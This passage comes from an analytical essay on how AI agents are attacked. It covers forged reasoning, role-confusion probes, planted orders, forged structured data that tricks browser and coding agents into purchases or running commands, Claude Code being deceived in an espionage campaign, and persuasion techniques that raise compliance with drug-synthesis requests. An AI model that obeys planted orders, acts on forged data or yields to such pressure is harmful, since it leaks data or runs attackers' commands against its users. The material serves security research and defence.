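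Ye and colleagues then hid the attack in web pages that an agent had to summarise. A planted order to upload a file of secrets worked at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26%. Adding forged reasoning after the order raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, the researchers replaced plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as the claim that the request is permitted because the user is wearing a green shirt. Absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. When another model reworded the justifications in more ordinary language while keeping their content, success fell from 61% to 10%. All four figures come from the jailbreak tests of forged reasoning, not from tests of planted orders.

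The rewording may have changed more than the style, since a calmer version of an argument can also be less forceful. Narrower edits on gpt-oss-20b make this explanation less likely, because they have little effect on an argument's strength. Replacing the phrase "The user", which often opens that model's reasoning, cut success from 61% to 42%. Turning the reasoning's clipped fragments into normal sentences cut it to 26%.

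The green-shirt result is easier to overinterpret. Each absurd passage still stated a rule, claimed that the request met it and drew the conclusion. The models evidently didn't check whether the rule made sense, but they may well have followed what the passage said. A forged passage that concluded the model should refuse would presumably have led to a refusal. Whether the models could still have been convinced depends on what being convinced requires. The result does show that, for text in this style, the quality of the reasons made hardly any difference.

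### Role probes

Ye and colleagues attribute these results to what they call role confusion, in which a model treats text as coming from a source other than the one on its label. They measured it with role probes. A probe is a simple classifier used to infer some fact from a model's hidden states.

To build theirs, they took stretches of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five different labels: system, user, chain of thought, assistant and tool. They ran the model on all five versions and recorded its hidden state at every token. The probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the totals into a probability for each role:

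P(role | hidden state)

The probability that the probe assigns to the user role is the token's "Userness", and the probability it assigns to chain of thought is the token's "CoTness". The wording was identical under every label, so the probe could only learn how the labels themselves change the hidden states.

The researchers first tried the probe on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%. The average was 83% when they removed every label and 85% when they put the whole conversation under the user label. In that last case, the reasoning had a Userness of only 2%.

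They then tested four models on 200 real conversations. To mimic a planted order, which puts text that sounds like a user under a tool label, they gave the users' messages a tool label and compared the Userness readings with those under the correct label. If the label alone determined Userness, it would fall to around zero under the tool label.

| Model | Userness under the user label | Userness under the tool label | Probability of the tool role under the tool label |
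|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The label shifted the readings slightly, but on every model the users' messages still looked like user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model stores "labelled as user" and "sounds like a user" as the same thing. The probe doesn't quite establish this, because its training on web text did not teach it to ignore conversational style. Style might therefore produce part of the same pattern even if the model doesn't treat the two alike. The researchers add in a footnote that the two are the same only up to overlapping projections.

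Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a very small network could track roles perfectly by looking back to the last special token and reading the role name after it. But in ordinary training data, short requests nearly always come from users and structured records from tools. A model that infers roles from content will therefore do about as well as one that reads the labels, so training does little to favor either method. The two methods give different results only when somebody writes a tool result that sounds like a user.

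Edelman and colleagues also show that style is not the only thing that determines which source a model attributes text to. They asked models whether a given snippet had come from a tool. In some tests the surrounding content was misleading, and in others the messages were random web text with imitations of the special tokens typed in ordinary characters. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong when the content was misleading but failed on the imitation tokens. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by misleading content than by the imitation tokens.

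Position also matters, at least on gpt-oss-20b. When Ye and colleagues moved that model's standard system prompt to the hundredth token, the probe gave it only about a 5% probability of being system text. The probe gave unlabelled text at the start of the stream a probability close to 100%.

### Planted orders

Case 2 involves a planted order and no forged reasoning, so Ye and colleagues tested such orders separately. They wrote 212 frames for a single order, which was to find a file of secrets and send it to an outside server. Some frames were explicit statements that the text came from the user, some imitated the message format of another model, and some were filler. The researchers put the framed orders into Wikipedia pages and ran 1,000 trials in which gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a page.

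They measured the Userness of only the order, not the frame or the rest of the page. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the trials with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in those with the highest. Frames that attributed the order to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness, so simply telling the model who was speaking seems to have worked.

Perhaps such frames are just better attacks, whatever the model makes of the source. To check, the researchers fitted an equation that allows for the role each frame declared:

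log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + adjustment for the declared role

The coefficient of 6.01 means a 10-percentage-point rise in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 (e to the power 0.601), even among frames that declare the same role. Small differences in spacing and format shifted Userness, and the success rate shifted with it.

All 1,000 trials used gpt-oss-20b, the only model that had often obeyed a plain planted order in the earlier test. Edelman and colleagues tested stronger models on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks. They compared how often a model carried out an attacker's task when the user asked for it and when a tool result contained it, disguised as a user's message. GPT-5.4 did so in 49.8% of cases when the user asked and 47.8% when the order was planted. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 28.6% and 29.7%. The gap was largest for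 Claude Opus 4.8, at 34.8% and 22.0%. These are nearly direct measurements of the two sides of Choi and colleagues' equation for instruction injection.

Differences between the tests may explain why the result for Opus 5 seems inconsistent with its very low failure rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. Edelman and colleagues let the attacker insert any characters, some of which many real tools would filter out. In a second test, they also made the attacker's tasks as innocent as the user's, such as forwarding an e-mail to a certain address. In that test, the planted order succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

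A model could do well on the benchmark by recognising orders that look like attacks, yet still be unable to tell who gave an order that looks normal. Ye and colleagues suspect that most current resistance relies on recognising suspicious orders in this way. Such resistance would be of limited help in Case 2, where the order looks routine.

### Is the confusion the cause?

Ye and colleagues claim that role confusion causes attacks to succeed, not just that it predicts success. An experiment supports this claim for forged reasoning. When they changed the style of the forgeries, average CoTness fell from 79% to 29% and the attacks mostly stopped working. But the change in style might have affected the model's behavior in some other way while also lowering CoTness. They also report that success rose from 9% to 90% as CoTness increased across 626 attempts, but those attempts include both the original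 and the reworded forgeries, so much of the rise may just reflect the effect of rewording.

The evidence on planted orders is more correlational. The researchers measured Userness before the model had written anything, so the response can't have affected the measurement. But a frame that looks official might raise both Userness and obedience without one causing the other.

The probe results also have limits. The four probed models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the largest commercial models may work differently. A linear probe finds only patterns that form a direction, so it would miss a correct record of the source that the model stored in some other way. Probes can also learn something broader than intended. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that a standard probe for detecting attacks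 on the model Qwen3-8B flagged 98% of passages that merely looked like attacks, while a probe whose training included such passages flagged 6%.

Russinovich ran a more direct test on two models by changing the role signal inside each one to see whether its behaviour changed. On gpt-oss-20b, steering along the direction that separates user text from tool text changed how often attacks succeeded, and successful attacks had higher Userness than failed ones at all 12 layers he examined. On Qwen3-30B, the same kind of steering had no effect and Userness did not predict whether attacks succeeded, but his other direction, for following planted instructions, did control the model's behaviour.

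This matters because Qwen3-30B is one of the four models in the table above. Its probe readings showed the same apparent confusion as the others, but Ye and colleagues tested planted orders only on gpt-oss-20b, the model where the causal link seems to hold. High Userness under a tool label is therefore weak evidence on its own that a planted order works by being mistaken for the user's.

Even the positive result on gpt-oss-20b needs careful interpretation. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that a steered direction may overlap with another that directly affects behaviour. It cites work in which steering for quite different properties changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, because those directions overlapped with the refusal direction. On gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich found that the role direction is substantially similar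 to the instruction-following direction. Steering along the role direction therefore also changes instruction-following, so we can't be sure which changed the outcome.

### Seeing the source and ignoring it

A model may misidentify where a text came from, or it may identify the source correctly and rank it wrongly. A clerk can make the same mistakes by misreading the signature on a letter, or by reading it correctly and obeying someone who has no authority. The instruction hierarchy requires a model to get both steps right, and the harmful act looks the same whichever one fails.

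The behavioural evidence is therefore ambiguous. *IHEval* (2025) reports that when instructions conflicted, most errors came from models treating the lower-ranking instruction as their main task. The models might have been mistaken about who gave the instruction or about whose instructions take priority. *Control Illusion* (2025) reports that models mentioned the conflict in at most 20.3% of cases, and one family of models never did, but a model can register a conflict without mentioning it.

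One way to test whether a model mistakes the source of planted text, or recognizes the source and obeys anyway, is to ask it who wrote the text. Edelman and colleagues did this after attacks that impersonate the user, and found that a model named the wrong source exactly when the attack had succeeded. If models regularly recognized the true source and ignored it, they should sometimes have obeyed the text and still attributed it correctly. This is the best evidence for the perception account, although an attacker can also influence the model's answer. When the researchers added an instruction to attribute everything to the tool, Gemma 4 31B named the right source almost every time but still obeyed the planted order. A probe on its hidden states still showed confusion about the source.

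Other studies place the failure later, between what a model represents internally and what it does. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found that models internally detected conflicts between system and user messages more strongly than conflicts involving social cues such as authority or consensus, yet consistently resolved only the social ones. In a study of small open models, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, built a probe that could tell whether the user had authorised a command or had only supplied it as material to summarise. The probe worked even when the researchers reversed the formatting cues it had seen in training. But when they edited the models' hidden states along the probe's direction during simulated attacks, the attack success rate stayed near its starting level of 34.6%. Editing along a direction taken from the difference between successful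 and failed attacks lowered it to 21.2%.

Information about the source can thus be present in a model without much affecting what it does. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives another example, from Llama-3.1-8B. One direction was unusually good at separating cases where the model followed the system from cases where it followed the user, but steering along it did almost nothing. Since the label is always in the stream, it would be surprising if no trace of it ever reached the hidden states. "Perceives the source" is better read as meaning that the parts of the model that choose the action use that trace.

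A model can also choose the right instruction and then respond wrongly. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides following the hierarchy into three steps: identifying the instructions, resolving the conflict and producing a response that fits. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses these steps to classify failures when messages of different rank set different tasks. In eight of nine models, the largest share of failures occurred at the last step, where the model stated the right choice of task and then gave a wrong answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, this accounted for 80.8% of 7,511 failures. Gemma4-12B-it was the exception, with 53.9% of its failures at the first step. These were ordinary conflicts in which no attacker tried to disguise a source, so they provide little evidence of how common each failure is under attack.

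Models also differ in which cues they follow. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied an instruction's position, role and label separately in 14 open models. When a policy placed first in the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases, while gpt-oss, when it acted, mostly followed the policy. A single explanation of why models obey the wrong source will probably not fit both families.

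The perception account has the better support for an e-mail that impersonates the user, as in Case 2, at least on the models where researchers have tested it by asking about the source or by steering. It fits less well when the planted text doesn't impersonate anyone. Russinovich studied attacks that change a detail of the agent's tool call, such as an address, but not which tool it calls. His probes did little better than chance at predicting the outcome from the hidden states at the planted text, but they could predict it once the model was writing out the altered detail.

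In those runs the model typically quoted the planted sentence in its reasoning and then adopted it, usually more than a thousand characters into its output. Steering the tool output cut success by 65% to 79% for attacks that claimed authority, but by only 34% for bare instructions. If the woman had asked her assistant to send the payroll file to the accountant, an outsider would need to change only the address. The assistant could copy the new address into its reasoning, correctly note that it came from an e-mail, and still send the file there.

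## Deception: the right task on false facts

Deceiving an agent here means deliberately giving it a false fact that it then acts on. In Case 3, the assistant obeys only the woman who asked it to deal with the mail. That task includes giving colleagues what they need, and the forged message gives the assistant a false fact about what the finance director needs.

Case 2 also involves a mistake of fact, since the assistant may treat the order as the user's. But that mistake gives the assistant a new task, while the forged message in Case 3 leaves the task unchanged and changes what seems to be the right way to do it. To avoid the harm in Case 2, the assistant would have to know who is giving it orders, whereas in Case 3 it would have to know a fact about the firm, namely that the director never asked for the file. The distinction is less clear when a user delegates a great deal, because a colleague's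 request is then partly an instruction and partly information about what the user would want.

*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the traditional view that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The definition above refers to acting on a fact because whether a language model has beliefs is a separate question. The false fact must still affect the action, so an assistant that would have sent the file even if it had known the truth was not deceived into sending it.

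### Forged data

An e-mail from a stranger reaches the model as a record with a sender, a subject and a body. The mail service fills in the sender and the stranger writes the body, but both end up in one text, with punctuation marking where each part begins and ends. Choi and colleagues call an attack on these boundaries "agent data injection".

Ordinary software reads such a record with a parser, a program that finds the boundaries by fixed rules. A language model has learned where boundaries usually fall from examples, so when part of the body looks like the start of another e-mail, the model may read it as one. The outsider can give this fake e-mail any sender he likes.

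In the notation of the earlier equation for planted orders, the attack succeeds when

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

On the right, the attacker's text (D_A) has moved from the untrusted data (D_U) to the trusted data (D_T), among the facts that the mail service vouches for. The instructions (I) stay the same.

Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with simple questions about tool output, such as who wrote the first comment. The models returned the attacker's false answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases on JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33.3% to 100% of cases on web page data. The web page figures may be higher partly because web agents generally don't flag boundary marks in the page as ordinary text, so the attacker could use the real ones.

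With JSON, forgeries using wrong or even unrelated punctuation deceived GPT-5.2 about as often as those that most closely imitated the real marks. The overall structure mattered more. A complete forged record worked at least 31.3% of the time on every model, but loose fields that did not form a proper record worked at most 20.0% of the time. We would expect this if models judge whether a record is real by how likely it seems, since a complete record looks more like a real one.

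The researchers also demonstrated three attacks on commercial agents.

One attack makes a browser agent click the wrong button. The agent sees a web page as a summary that gives each element a number. An attacker posts a product review containing a fake description of a "Read More" button, with the number of the page's real "Buy Now" button. When a user asks for a summary of the reviews, the agent tries to read more of them and buys the product instead. This worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's Atlas browser, where the identifiers are random, so an attacker can't predict them.

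In the second, the attacker impersonates a trusted author. A programmer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an online discussion. A stranger has posted a comment containing text that looks like a separate comment from the maintainer, with a command in it. The agent mistakes this command for the maintainer's fix and runs it on the programmer's computer. The programmer had taken care to name a trustworthy source, and the agent tried to follow that source.

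In the third, the agent has to review a proposed software change and merge it if it looks good. The attacker's description of the change includes a forged record of the agent fetching the code, and a harmless version of that code. The agent reviews the harmless version, finds nothing wrong and merges the malicious one. This has no obvious human equivalent, because people are rarely wrong about whether they have just opened a file. An agent can be wrong about this because its only record of what it did a minute ago may be text in the same stream as the attacker's.

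The second and third attacks worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Choi and colleagues also got ChatGPT and Claude to name the wrong person when a user asked who had sent an e-mail, which is very close to Case 3.

All three coding agents ask the user for permission before running a command, but the user relies on the deceived agent for information. In one demonstration, Claude Code's request described the malicious package as the one the maintainer had suggested. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without saying what it would click on.

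The researchers ran 108 forged-data attacks and 935 planted orders on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, using GPT-5.2 with a range of defences. Planted orders succeeded between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time. Forged data succeeded up to 50.0% of the time, and only one defence, a strict system that tracks the origin of every piece of data, stopped it completely. Another defence, which uses a second model to judge whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, let 94 of the 108 forged-data attacks through, because the actions did fit the request given what the agent took to be true. It correctly identified the forged data as the problem in only one of the other 14.

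The true gap between the two attacks is probably smaller than in these figures. The planted orders came from an existing public collection, and developers have had years to train models against that older kind of attack, while the researchers designed the forged-data attacks themselves. When Edelman and colleagues disguised planted orders more carefully, GPT-5.4 obeyed nearly half of them on AgentDojo.

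As of July 2026, The Hacker News had found no public report of anyone using forged data in a real attack. Woohyuk Choi told the site that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack works. He said his team had not heard of any fix.

### False stories

An outsider can also deceive an agent without changing the structure of its data. Choi and colleagues mention an attack in which job applicants hide invented experience in their résumés to sway the model screening them. The model correctly reads the text as part of the résumé and gives the applicant credit for it. The forged message in Case 3 could work the same way if the assistant simply believes the false information about who wrote it.

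OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes a real prompt injection e-mail that outside researchers reported in 2025. The e-mail reads like a friendly follow-up to a meeting the previous Thursday. It lists ordinary office chores connected with a restructuring, then states that the user's assistant is fully authorized to take an employee's name and address from the inbox and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked on ChatGPT 50% of the time.

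That rate applies to one request, in which the user asked ChatGPT to check every source in the day's e-mails that could be relevant to her process for new employees. Such a broad request makes a message about employee records seem relevant. The e-mail lies about the circumstances and also tells the assistant what to do, so it isn't a pure case of deception. Its claim of authorization is both a false statement about the firm and an attempt to assert authority the sender doesn't have.

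OpenAI notes that filters designed to catch malicious inputs usually miss fully developed attacks of this sort, because spotting one becomes as hard as spotting a lie, "often without necessary context". Case 3 is even harder, because a real finance director might send exactly the same words. No filter that checks only the message could tell a genuine message from a fake one, however well trained. That would take other information, perhaps the sender's address or what the director says when someone phones him.

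*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) examined agents that search for sources and write long reports, and found that even limited exposure to credible-looking false documents could lead them to adopt the false conclusion. Planted falsehoods can also do harm long after an agent reads them. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security firm Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page enters an agent's long-term memory, and the agent retrieves it as fact weeks later during an unrelated task. By then, neither the agent nor its user may have any reason to connect the claim with the page.

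### What the spies told Claude

In the most serious known case of people deceiving an AI with a false story, the deceivers were the AI's own users. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while human operators chose the targets and approved the major steps.

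The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Real firms do hire people to look for weaknesses by breaking into their systems, so the story gave an innocent explanation for work that would otherwise look like an attack. The attackers' software also split the operation into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the instances of Claude performing them did not see the wider plan.

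The operators were Claude's users, which makes this a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection. They lied to Claude about doing defensive testing, and they kept information from it by dividing up the work. Philosophers often distinguish these two acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think preventing someone from learning the truth only leaves him ignorant, rather than deceiving him. Here the two worked together, because the missing context might have exposed the lie.

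Anthropic writes that the operators "convinced" Claude, but its report includes no experiment that separates the effect of the story from the effect of splitting the work into small tasks. Claude might have done much of the work without any story if each request had looked routine enough. Some of the later tasks also fitted the story badly. In the attack on one technology company, Claude searched the stolen data for proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value, which would be odd for a defensive tester. Whether Claude should have noticed the mismatch depends on how much of the operation a single instance could see.

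### The innocent agent

When someone does harm because another person has hidden the facts from them, criminal law treats the act as the deceiver's. If a nurse injects a patient from a syringe that someone else has secretly filled with poison, the injection counts as the poisoner's act. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide to the federal criminal code, illustrates the principle with the 1840 English case of Michael. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave poison to the baby's nurse and called it medicine. The nurse never gave it to the baby, but the nurse's five-year-old son found the vial and did so. Under the principle, the boy's act counts as the mother's, so she is guilty of murder.

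The idea goes back at least to *Rex v Saunders and Archer* (1573), in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing it was poisoned, gave it to their daughter, who died. The court found him guilty of murdering the child and found his wife innocent. Williams (1992) points out in *Innocent Agency and Causation* that the instigator in such cases is not an accessory to what the innocent agent did, which was not a crime.

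Case 3 fits this pattern well. Sending a file to a colleague who needs it is as routine as giving a prescribed injection, and only the outsider knows why sending it is harmful. The comparison is an analogy, though, because the Australian code refers to the conduct of another person, and a court might regard the assistant as the outsider's tool.

The legal principle is less useful for telling deception apart from other ways of steering an agent. According to the Attorney-General's Department, it also covers a go-between who fetches stolen goods because of threats, and the prosecution does not have to prove that the go-between was innocent. It must still prove that the defendant intentionally brought about the go-between's conduct. A passenger who secretly gives a driver alcohol therefore procures the offence of drunk driving, though the driver has accepted no false argument and obeyed no order.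 The outsider who uses a meaningless string in Case 1 might meet the same test. Procuring corresponds quite closely to steering an agent into harm by any route, and the agent's ignorance in Case 3 is a further fact about how the outsider steered it.

### When should the agent have checked?

A nurse's ignorance is a weaker excuse if the syringe had the wrong label and she never looked at it. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. Applied loosely to an AI agent, it depends on whether the agent could have made a check that the deceiver didn't control, and whether that check would have taken little effort compared with the possible harm.

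Agents often act on false information even when they have reason to doubt it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the tool results given to 14 models. When the altered web search results contained a plausible wrong answer, the models repeated it 68.0% of the time on average, and 56.4% of the time on questions they answered correctly without a search. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named a monkey called Albert II after reading the altered results.

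Some models questioned the altered result in their written reasoning, and even mentioned the right answer, but still gave the user the wrong one without any warning. Simply instructing models to verify what tools return reduced the problem and largely preserved their accuracy when the results were correct. At least for factual questions, then, the models often failed to make an easy check.

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes a study of harmful actions in which five models received 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and schedule changes. Each model first rated a notice's credibility on a seven-point scale, then received a user's request to act on it, with simulated tools for doing so. The models took the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated 3 or lower, depending on the model.

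The models behaved more carefully when they had to rate whether a notice was credible. Without the rating, harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average.

But caution also prevents legitimate work, and any standard of reasonable care has to account for that. A short warning about misleading notices reduced Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also reduced its correct handling of genuine notices from 89% to 48%. If one notice in a hundred were false, the warning would prevent 22 harmful actions and about 4,060 legitimate ones per 10,000 notices. It would be worth using only if a harmful action were more than about 185 times as bad as an unfinished task. Leaking every employee's bank details might well be that bad, but a wrong calendar entry would not. A reasonable agent should therefore check more carefully when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse.

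In Case 3, what the assistant should have done also depends on how the outsider forged the message. If the sender's address was plainly not the finance director's, the assistant was careless not to compare it with his earlier e-mails. If the outsider had broken into the director's mailbox, the address would have matched those e-mails. Asking the woman might still have helped, since she could telephone the director.

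With agent data injection, the mail service's record still shows the true sender, but the model misreads it. The model might misread the record again if told to recheck it, so an ordinary program would have to do the checking. The wording of the question to the user also matters, because she would probably approve sending the payroll file to the finance director, but perhaps not to an address that has never been used to write to the firm.

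### Persuading or replacing the evidence

Some philosophers think the traditional definition of deception should also require the deceiver to produce evidence that the other person relies on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew gets Ben to believe that there are vampires in England. On this view, Andrew doesn't deceive Ben if he does it by operating on Ben's brain or by giving him a book that someone else wrote to prove that vampires exist. He does deceive Ben if he writes the book himself and Ben believes it.

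The distinction between the brain operation and the book is useful for the payroll cases. The string in Case 1 is more like the operation, while the forged message in Case 3 is evidence the outsider made. Excluding other people's books seems too narrow for security purposes, though. An outsider who sends the assistant someone else's false report, knowing it is false, plants a false fact just as effectively as if he had written the report himself.

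Forged data falls somewhere between the operation and the book. The attack exploits a flaw in how the model reads punctuation, and the model never checks whether the forged sender is plausible. But once it has misread the record, it treats the forged name as evidence. A request that seems to come from the maintainer carries weight because the user asked for the maintainer's fix, and a different name would not have had the same effect.

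A false story has to be made somewhat believable. If the sender of an e-mail claims to be a colleague, details like last Thursday's meeting make the claim easier for the assistant to accept. This involves a little persuasion, but only about whether to believe the sender. The source of a fact can matter a great deal by itself. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted wrong calculations much more often when these came from a code tool than when the user supplied the same results.

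The findings of Kanaan and colleagues fit neither description as neatly. One model, Qwen3-14B, took the harmful action on 99% of the notices it had rated untrustworthy, and reminding it of its rating made no difference. The notices probably didn't deceive it, since it apparently would have done what the user asked whether or not it trusted them. The same reminder reduced Gemma-2-9B-IT's harmful actions across all the notices from 83% to 56%, so its doubts did affect its actions once it was reminded of them. Rating a notice untrustworthy is weaker than knowing it is false, and the researchers warn that the rating doesn't measure internal belief. A clearer experiment would be to tell a model the truth just before it acts and see whether it stops.

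If the assistant in Case 3 would stop, the outsider succeeded mainly by giving it false information. He didn't need to change how it weighs a colleague's request against the confidentiality of the file, and an assistant with flawless judgement might have done the same with the same information. In Case 5, all the facts are correct, and a more careful reasoner could have found the mistake using only the information provided.

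## Persuasion, manipulation and social pressure

The outsider in Case 4 is openly a stranger and relies on a commanding tone, praise and a claim of urgency. If the assistant sends him the payroll file, most people would say he manipulated it. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and they developed their accounts for people, who have feelings and something to lose.

Manipulation is usually contrasted with both rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion means influencing someone by giving them reasons they can examine and reject. Coercion means attaching such strong incentives to an act that we couldn't expect any rational person to refuse. Some influence fits none of these three categories. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. A good suit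 is little evidence of what someone is like every day, but it would be odd to call wearing one manipulative.

The concept of coercion is hard to apply to an e-mail assistant, because it isn't clear what the assistant would lose if an outsider carried out a threat. Threats and promises of reward did slightly better than the average attack in Gray Swan's Arena. But unless the assistant has something at stake, a threat works either as a claim about what will happen or as wording that happens to change the model's output.

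### Rival accounts of manipulation

On one common view, manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message changes what someone does without entering their deliberation. The string in Case 1 comes close to this. Case 4 probably doesn't, because the assistant can process the outsider's sentences as sentences and may discuss them in its chain of thought. The literal reading also leaves out guilt trips and nagging, which are standard examples of manipulation.

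Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a less demanding version in 2019. They defined manipulation as hidden influence, which works in a way the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. There is no agreed test of what a language model is aware of. The closest observable sign is whether its written reasoning mentions the tactic, and by that standard the same flattering e-mail might manipulate an assistant on one run and not on the next. The definition has trouble with people too, since a teenager can manipulate his parents into buying him a new phone by nagging them openly.

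Moti Gorin's account doesn't require secrecy and describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Case 4 clearly fits this description, since a commanding tone and a compliment have no bearing on whether a stranger should have the payroll file. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such accounts don't settle which reasons count, because what someone has reason to do can differ from what he thinks he has reason to do. When an assistant acts on a user's behalf, the user's reasons seem the obvious standard.

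Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator induces a fault in the target, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or too much attention to something that hardly matters. The claim that there is no time to check is presumably false, so that part of Case 4 counts. The praise counts if it leads the assistant to overrate its own judgement. The commanding tone is harder to classify because it isn't an assertion. If the deadline were real, there might be little manipulation left in the e-mail on a trickery account, but there would still be plenty on Gorin's.

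A third group has pressure in mind. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced he should take a drug but takes it to avoid upsetting his doctor. The outsider's tone resembles the doctor's, but the patient has a relationship to protect, and we would have to explain what an assistant risks by displeasing a stranger. Praise doesn't count as pressure in this sense.

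Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers both sorts, since it counts influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. Similarly, manipulation here means influence that bypasses the weighing of reasons or exploits a weakness in it. All of Case 4 then counts as manipulation, if models really have the weakness the outsider hopes to exploit. Noggle objects that joining two accounts with an "or" doesn't explain what they have in common. He proposes that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that pressure induces the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement. An assistant would make that mistake if it concluded that it should keep the file confidential but sent it anyway. Experiments on factual questions have produced behaviour that looks a lot like this.

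Michael Klenk focuses on the manipulator instead. He holds that someone manipulates if he influences another person without caring whether his method reveals any reasons to that person. We can apply this definition to Case 4 without knowing anything about the model's internals, but for the same reason it can't explain why the model complied. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition is possible and thinks the concept rests on a metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. This metaphor doesn't help much with language models, because they are mechanisms whether or not anyone is manipulating them.

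### The Wharton experiments

Security researchers treat persuasion as a method of jailbreaking. In 2024 Yi Zeng and colleagues catalogued forty persuasion techniques in thirteen groups. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) condensed those most relevant to jailbreaks into six categories, one of which covers appeals to logic and evidence and another coercion. Such catalogues are useful for building filters, but they use "persuasion" for methods that philosophers try to distinguish, such as rational argument and coercion.

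*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, PNAS, May 2026) is the largest test of the social techniques. One coauthor is Robert Cialdini, a psychologist known for describing seven principles by which people influence each other. The study covers three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

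Every conversation asked for help in making a regulated drug or a chemical used to produce one. For each principle the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length, tone and context that didn't use the principle. They ran each combination 500 times:

3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 versions × 500 = 126,000 conversations

A language model graded each answer as no, partial or full compliance, where partial meant that the answer held back key details such as quantities. Two people checked a sample, and their ratings correlated reasonably well with the model's (ρ ≈ 0.73). *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the published rates count compliance "in some capacity", so they presumably include partial answers.

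Overall, the persuasive versions raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | What the persuasive version added | Control | Persuasive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier request | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A relative asks instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Others commonly do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous expert asks instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
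| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has taken trouble to help the model | 24% | 31% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with requests involving a steroid rose from 6% to 66% when the person asking changed from an unknown woman to the model's "sister".

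An earlier pilot found larger effects. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small model without a reasoning step, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1% across 28,000 conversations. The researchers think the effect in the later study was smaller partly because the newer models reason and partly because an insult is an easier request.

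Case 4 contains versions of authority, scarcity and liking, which were among the weaker principles in the main study. The Wharton prompts all came from the user, whereas the appeals in Case 4 come from an outsider's e-mail, and the outsider has no standing to ask the assistant for anything.

### Were the models persuaded as people are?

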